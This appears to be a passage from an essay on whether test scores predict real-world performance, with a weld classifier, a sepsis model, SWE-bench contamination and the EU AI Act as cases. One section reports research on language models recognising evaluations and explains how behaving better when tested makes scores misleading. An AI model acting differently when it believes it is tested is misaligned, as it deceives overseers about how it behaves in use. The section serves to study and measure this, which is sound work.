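The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. The proof shows why this term is necessary. Let h be the engineers' hypothesis and h* the one with the lowest sum.

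1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most half the divergence above the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
3. The share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up leaves the two errors of h*, whose sum is λ. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that λ is zero if the source and target share one correct labelling rule and the class contains it. If λ is large, no hypothesis in the class does well on both distributions, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

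Engineers can't estimate λ from unlabelled photographs, because target error depends on target labels. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating λ usually requires some labelled cases from the target. But engineers with enough labelled target cases could test their classifier on them directly. Otherwise, they have to argue from what they know about welds that λ is small.

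### What unlabelled photographs leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can, in general, avoid λ by making better use of the unlabelled photographs. The paper examines three assumptions: that the relation between input and label stays the same, that the unlabelled distributions are similar, and that some hypothesis in a known small class has low error on both. Without labels from the target, the first assumption isn't sufficient with only one of the others. This result covers every learning procedure, including those that use the unlabelled target cases to choose a hypothesis.

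One of their examples translates easily to welds. Imagine that plant A's photographs show 100 different line lengths, all odd numbers of hundredths of a millimetre, and every weld is sound. Plant B's photographs show 100 even lengths in between, and every weld is cracked. No length occurs in both plants, so no photograph has different correct labels in the two plants. The two distributions are very similar, since the share of photographs in any interval differs by at most one percentage point. Each plant has a perfect cut-off rule, but no cut-off is good for both, because λ is 99 per cent. A procedure that learns from plant A will sensibly call everything sound and be wrong about every weld in plant B.

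The example is artificial, but it shows why the assumption that "the same photograph means the same thing everywhere" is weaker than it sounds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that when possible inputs far outnumber sampled ones, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Almost any labels will then be consistent with the assumption. To use it, engineers also have to assume something about *similar* photographs.

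The same paper warns that reweighting training samples to resemble the unlabelled target cases can greatly improve the result in one task and badly harm it in another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data. This doesn't affect the 5 per cent calculated for the welds, because the engineers know the plants' shares and reweight the test results of a finished classifier.

Another popular approach is to train a network to represent source and target inputs so that they are indistinguishable. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a counterexample showing that such a representation, even with low source error, doesn't ensure success on the target. For example, a network might reduce each photograph to one number that has the same distribution in both plants, even though high numbers go with cracks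 in plant A and with sound welds in plant B.

More unlabelled data helps if the assumptions are strong enough, though the amount needed may be enormous. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, nearly all of that sample can be unlabelled target cases, which cost much less than labelled ones.

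A few labels from the target are more useful. In their work on learning from different domains, Ben-David and colleagues analyse procedures that minimise a weighted average of source and target errors. If the target errors get 80 per cent of the weight, the gap between this average and the target error is at most a fifth of what the divergence and λ would allow if only source errors were used. But a small target sample gives noisy estimates, so the best weight depends on how many labels come from each domain and how far apart the distributions are.

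### Prediction ranges under gradual change

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability but can tolerate some departure from it. The method gives a range of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers compare a program's estimates of crack depth with measurements on 99 welds that it wasn't trained on. For a range that is right 90 per cent of the time, they take the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.4 millimetres, and predict that the depth of the next crack is within 0.4 millimetres of the program's estimate. If the 99 welds and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent probability of being among the 90 smallest.

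Barber and colleagues calculated how much of the 90 per cent survives when the welds aren't exchangeable. Imagine swapping the new weld with one of the old ones. Under exchangeability, the swap leaves the distribution of the whole sequence unchanged. Otherwise, the total variation distance between the sequences before and after the swap measures the damage. If the engineers give old weld i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability of a correct range falls short of the target by at most

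(w₁ × distance₁ + … + wₙ × distanceₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

For independent welds, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the old weld and the new one. Suppose the drift is gradual, so that the total variation distance between a weld made k welds ago and the new one is 0.1 × k percentage points. With equal weights, the shortfall is at most 9.9 points, so the range is right at least 80.1 per cent of the time. If each weld counts 5 per cent less than the one after it, the shortfall is at most 3.7 points, but the range then depends mainly on the last few dozen welds, which often makes it wider. Giving every old weld zero weight would eliminate the shortfall, but the range would then include every possible depth.

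A sharper version of the bound compares only the program's errors before and after the swap. If the plant repaints its walls and the program ignores the background, the change hardly affects the bound. This makes the bound more useful for photographs, which contain much that is unrelated to cracks.

Reweighting by known probabilities can correct a large shift if the form of the shift is known. Barber and colleagues' fixed weights suit small shifts of unknown form, and they lose no coverage if the cases are exchangeable. However, users must choose the weights without looking at the data. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless if the distances are large, so users need some prior knowledge about the shift. The researchers think qualitative knowledge will probably be enough, such as knowing that the change is gradual. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026)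 connects the same swap distances with permutation tests, which judge a result by comparing it with results from rearranged data. This extends the use of the idea, but users still need outside knowledge to say that the distances are small.

Barber and colleagues also describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that widens the next ranges if too many recent answers have fallen outside theirs, and narrows them if too few have. Using it for the welds would require an inspector to measure crack depths continually. The method also adjusts only after failures have happened, which is acceptable for electricity forecasts but less so for pressure vessels.

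### Grünwald and Shafer on realistic assumptions

Grünwald considers the i.i.d. assumption realistic in some situations, but Shafer doubts that even exchangeability is reasonable in many applications. He cites the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished the risk faced by an insurance company, which can rely on the law of large numbers, from the uncertainty faced by a businessman, who gets few repeated chances under constant conditions. Shafer also notes that by 1960 Neyman was declaring that every serious scientific study dealt with some chance mechanism that evolves over time.

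Methods based on the assumption often work even though it often fails. Shafer's explanation is that they rely less on a stable distribution of inputs than on a stable relation between inputs and labels. This is plausible, but it explains good predictions better than it supports a particular error rate. Even if the relation never changes, the weld classifier's error can rise from 2 to 5 per cent because harder photographs become more common.

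Shafer thinks the more important question is whether prediction happens *on-line*, meaning that the forecaster learns each correct answer before making the next prediction. He and his colleagues showed that such a forecaster can give probabilities that pass statistical tests whatever happens, without assuming that the cases come from any distribution. He contrasts this forecaster with a juror, who gets no such feedback and hears opposing lawyers compare the case with quite different sets of past cases. A manufacturer that inspects only the welds its classifier flags is more like the juror, because it rarely discovers the cracks the classifier missed.

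Grünwald and Shafer need not disagree about welds. Random draws from an archive are i.i.d. or exchangeable by design, but Shafer's doubts seem better founded when the conclusion extends over years of production.

Sterkenburg separates these two situations. He says that even if the assumption is reasonable while a procedure learns, a shift in the intended application threatens the stability of the true error, and with it the robustness of the learned hypothesis. He cites Freiesleben and Grote (2023) on robustness and Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024) on reliability. Two classifiers can be equally reliable on one distribution but differ in robustness. For example, a classifier that errs on 2 per cent of photographs from each plant has the same 2 per cent error on the test mixture as the weld classifier. When plant B's share rises to 40 per cent, its error stays at 2 per cent, while the weld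 classifier's rises to 5. A manufacturer that expects its orders to change should prefer the classifier with the stable error, but can't identify it from the overall test score.

### What can support the premise

The engineers can support the premise by sampling if they draw the test photographs from the intended application. After the first month of use, they could use a random number generator to select 300 of that month's photographs for inspectors to label. The usual calculation then gives a limit for that month without any assumption about lamps or plants. Condurache recommends collecting data throughout a system's life when the problem varies a lot, so that the sample continues to reflect the conditions of use.

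Each such sample covers only existing photographs. Small regular checks can also miss a change. Suppose inspectors label 100 random photographs a month and raise an alarm if they find five or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 2 per cent, they will raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of months. If it rises to 5 per cent, they will miss the increase in 44 per cent of months. A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the error rate has not changed.

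To conclude anything about next month, the engineers need reasons to expect that whatever produces the photographs and the labels will stay the same. Those reasons are causal knowledge about the lamp, the camera, the steel and the inspectors' instructions, and about who might change them. If wiping off the chalk didn't change the classifier's answers, the engineers needn't worry when inspectors stop using chalk. If dimming the lamp made it miss cracks, they know to check the lamp. Causal knowledge can also support a judgement about λ. A metallurgist may be able to say whether cracks in thick plate look enough like cracks in thin plate for one rule to work on both. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that an expert in the subject should be able to assess the assumptions used in this field, and their impression is that very few current assumptions meet this and their other requirements.

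For plant C, the engineers have no sample and perhaps little causal knowledge. They can still argue that the classifier succeeded elsewhere because it responds to cracks, so it will succeed wherever cracks look the same. This argument is abductive, so van Fraassen's objection applies: the true explanation may be one that nobody has considered. Experiments in plants A and B can rule out chalk as the explanation, but they can't rule out the effect of some feature of plant C that no one has seen. The argument also doesn't produce an error rate. It may be a good enough reason to try the classifier in plant C while inspectors still examine every weld. The few hundred labels from that trial would give the manufacturer its first sample from the plant.

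## How far tests have matched applications in practice

The weld classifier is a made-up example, but researchers have often compared the test scores of real systems with their performance on new cases. Some scores predicted that performance better than theorists had feared. Others were misleading because the test cases differed from those in use, or because the system had already learned from the test cases.

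### The cost of reusing a test sample

The limits on the weld classifier's error assume the engineers test one finished classifier, only once. In practice, people test a version, change it and test it again on the same cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, and that reusing it seems to invalidate the guarantee.

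Suppose the engineers fix 1,000 candidate classifiers in advance, test them all on the same 1,000 photographs and install the one with the fewest errors. Dividing the 5 per cent risk equally among the candidates, as in the bound for a finite class, gives a Hoeffding margin of

√(ln(1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 7.0 percentage points

The margin for a single candidate is 3.9 points, and adding the other 999 less than doubles it. This holds only if the engineers complete the list of candidates before they see any scores, as Peirce's rule of predesignation requires.

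Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied what happens when people break that rule by letting earlier scores influence what they test next. In an extreme example, the engineers write 1,000 programs that each assign labels by coin toss. The best of them will typically get about 55 per cent of the 1,000 test photographs right. The engineers then build another program that takes a majority vote of the 1,000, after reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50 per cent. It will get about 79 per cent of the test photographs right, but only 50 per cent of new ones. The engineers never saw the test labels, but the scores contained enough information about them to produce the higher result on the test.

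Dwork and colleagues show that counting the possible test results puts a limit on the damage. If the test results so far could have come out in N different ways, they could have led the engineers to at most N different final classifiers, so the bound for a list of N classifiers applies. The table applies this argument to a classifier that the engineers choose after 1,000 earlier tests on the same 1,000 photographs.

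| What the engineers learned from the earlier tests | 95% margin for the final classifier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 points |
| A yes or no each time, with at most ten answers of "no" | 17 points |
| A yes or no each time | 59 points |
| The exact score each time | Over 100 points, so no guarantee |

Limiting the "no" answers helps because 1,000 tests with at most ten "no" answers can come out in only about 10^23 ways, compared with about 10^301 ways without the limit.

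Dwork and colleagues also designed a "reusable holdout", a program that controls analysts' access to the test sample. If a result on the training sample also holds on the test sample, the program only confirms that it does. Otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added. This lets analysts ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the test sample, provided they don't overfit too often. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure with a sample of n cases can reliably answer more than roughly n² such questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

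### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

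Every classifier did worse on the new images. The table shows the strongest model on each original test set and an older, weaker one.

| Test set and model | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on new test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, strongest model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

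Chance can't explain the drops, since sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way. Recht and colleagues found that the more accurate models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models kept almost the same ranking. If reuse of the old tests had caused the drops, it would probably have inflated the newest models' scores most, because their designers had the longest record of earlier scores to learn from. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

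Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To build ImageNet, workers on a crowdsourcing site had picked the images that showed a given object. The researchers repeated this step and recorded each image's selection rate, the share of workers who picked it. They then assembled three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the set with the highest selection rates, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the set whose rates were closest to the original's, it was 11.8 points lower. A detail of the labelling process therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

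Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured how often workers picked each image and corrected for a bias in the matching. This left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5. The bias arises because the share of workers who pick an image is a noisy measure when it is based on only about ten workers. Some hard images get a high share by luck, so a new set can match the old one in measured shares and still be harder.

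These studies support using a test to choose between classifiers, because the ranking held. They are less reassuring for the weld manufacturer, which needs to know the error rate itself, because accuracy changed by more than ten points in a careful attempt to draw new images in the same way.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test of the effect of reusing a test set. It randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, are hidden until the end. Because the split is random, a public score higher than the private one is a sign of overfitting rather than of harder cases in the private part. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had claimed that such comparisons frequently reveal significant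 overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting in 120 competitions and found little. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores usually agreed closely. The three clear exceptions had other problems. In one, the organisers' split of the data was not truly random. Another had a public test set of only 90 cases, and the third had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

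Overfitting would matter most among the best submissions. In a speech recognition contest, teams made 24,263 submissions, and the public test had only 3,171 cases. Even if the teams had fixed all their submissions beforehand, Hoeffding's margin would have been about 4.5 points. The top tenth of submissions did about as well on the private cases as on the public ones, if anything slightly better. In an insurance contest, the top submissions did about one point worse on the private cases. Roelofs and colleagues found more small gaps between public and private scores than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but the effects were typically below one percentage point.

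The 2014 claim and the 2019 finding are partly compatible, because a difference can be statistically significant on 200,000 cases and still be too small to matter. But the fear that contestants would climb the public ranking without really improving was mostly wrong. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" by the results.

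Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set did no harm. Researchers tend to build on a new model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so they take little information from the test set. They also train similar models on the same data, so there are far fewer really different candidates than submissions. Neither reason would apply to engineers who reversed the answers of low-scoring programs and took a vote, so we can't conclude that reuse is harmless in general.

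Results are more mixed for smaller searches. Practitioners often try many settings of a learning procedure and keep the one with the best validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40 per cent of the searches it examined ended with a setting that was worse on new cases than one the search had already found. Using repeated cross-validation instead of a single held-out sample substantially reduced the problem.

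### A sepsis model in the hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A random test sample of that size would estimate the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points by Hoeffding's formula, but only for those health systems and years.

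Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2021 that the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays.

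Part of the gap came from differences in the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, according to one of the researchers, Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. In the weld example, this is like changing the inspection standard.

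The first model also had a problem similar to the chalk marks. It used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatments or medical tests. The intended application therefore includes a point in time as well as a place. A model can score well on a random sample of patients and still be useless as an early warning, because the warning has to come before the doctors act.

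Conditions also changed within the same hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names distribution shift as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. In validations of the first model at other hospitals, AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

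Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had started using it. The AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests at three sites, so this time the developer's tests were a fair guide to how well the model ranks patients. But the hospitals had first adjusted the model to their own past records, and the study can't show how well it would have performed without this step.

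Even when a model ranks patients well, its users still have to decide which scores should trigger an alert. For each system, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model detected 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate among patients studied | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
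| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied its alert threshold from another system could miss far more patients than it expected, or flag far too many. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer. If Oregon's sepsis rate fell to MetroHealth's 1.8 per cent and nothing else changed, only about 8 per cent of Oregon's alerts would be correct.

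The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model is unreliable then if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. The alerts may also have affected the labels, because the study counts a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

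### Coding tests that models had already seen

Developers who reused test sets on ImageNet and Kaggle learned only their models' scores. Developers of language models face a more direct problem, because they train on huge amounts of public text, which can include the test questions and their answers.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, and developers went on to use it widely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of it.

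The auditors used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement, so their developers had evidently trained them on at least part of the test. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't mention. The model had learned about it from the project's release notes.

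The same audit found faulty tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they judged 59.4 per cent of the problems to be seriously flawed. Some tests required details that the description had left open, such as the name of a new function, while others checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI picked problems on which a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems, about 82, still make up 16 per cent of all 500.

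Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes, while prior exposure to the problems raises them. OpenAI also found that a model that has seen a problem is more likely to pass tests for requirements that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. These make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Prior exposure need not account for the whole rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems, but it means that the rise cannot be read as a gain in programming skill.

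More test problems of the same kind would not have helped. A developer who trains on public code can break Peirce's rule about fresh cases without noticing. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less evidence of exposure. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the older benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

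### Systems that can recognise a test

Even if a developer writes new problems, keeps them secret and checks every one, the score might be a poor guide to performance in use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested. It cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who asked models whether a given exchange came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The models' judgements of how authentic a scenario was agreed closely with people's. Typical signs of a test were specialised evaluation terms, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal tone. The same review mentions that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, during a test of finding information in a long text, produced an unprompted comment that it might be undergoing a test.

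Recognising a test does no harm by itself. The score becomes misleading only if the model's behaviour also depends on that recognition. Suppose that a model takes 80 per cent of tests for tests, and also takes 5 per cent of the cases in real use for tests. It makes errors in 1 per cent of the cases it takes for tests and in 9 per cent of the others. Its two error rates are then

in tests: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 9% = 2.6%

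in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 9% = 8.6%

In general, the gap between them is

(share of tests recognised − share of uses mistaken for tests) × (error when unrecognised − error when recognised)

The gap disappears if either bracket is zero, which happens if the model can't tell tests from use or behaves the same way in both. The gap doesn't depend on the number of tests, so more tests wouldn't close it. A thousand tests would give an estimate near 2.6 per cent, which is wrong, and a million would only bring the estimate closer to that figure.

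This is a failure of exchangeability. At the rates above, 1,000 tests and 1,000 cases from use would produce about 26 and 86 errors, respectively. If the cases were exchangeable, each error would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur less than once in a hundred million times. People will notice the imbalance only if they also check the cases from use.

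Reweighting could correct the result if the testers knew which cases the model had taken for tests and how often it does so in use. It fails when the model recognises every test, because the sample then contains no case that the model took for real use, just as the weld sample contained no photographs from plant C. Removing the cues that Needham and colleagues identified should help, and because people and models largely agreed, human reviewers can find many of them. They may still overlook a cue that only the model responds to. Sampling from real use is safer, since the sampled cases carry the same cues as other cases in use. However, waiting for a dangerous error to occur in use may be unacceptable.

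The published evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than any general estimate of how much this changes their behaviour. Both the recognition and the change in behaviour have to be measured for each model and each kind of test, because a result for one model or test may not hold for another.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law now requires test data to match the intended use of some AI systems. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act defines as "high-risk". As it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 10*), it requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must judge these qualities in view of the system's intended purpose.

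The article requires data sets to take into account the features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting for which the developer intends the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying. If they build a high-risk system without training a model on data, these requirements apply only to the test data. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that the labels should be representative and as free of errors as possible, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

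These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 10 sets no number for "sufficiently representative". If the weld classifier fell under the Act, the manufacturer would struggle to defend a test sample with 10 per cent of its photographs from plant B when the system gets 40 per cent of its photographs from there. Defending the sample would be easier if the manufacturer reported each plant's error rate separately and reweighted them. The sepsis studies suggest that a developer who sells one model to hundreds of sites can't meet such a standard with a single sample, because even the right alert threshold differed between hospitals. The article allows developers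 to meet its requirements by combining data sets, so they could add a local sample for each new site.
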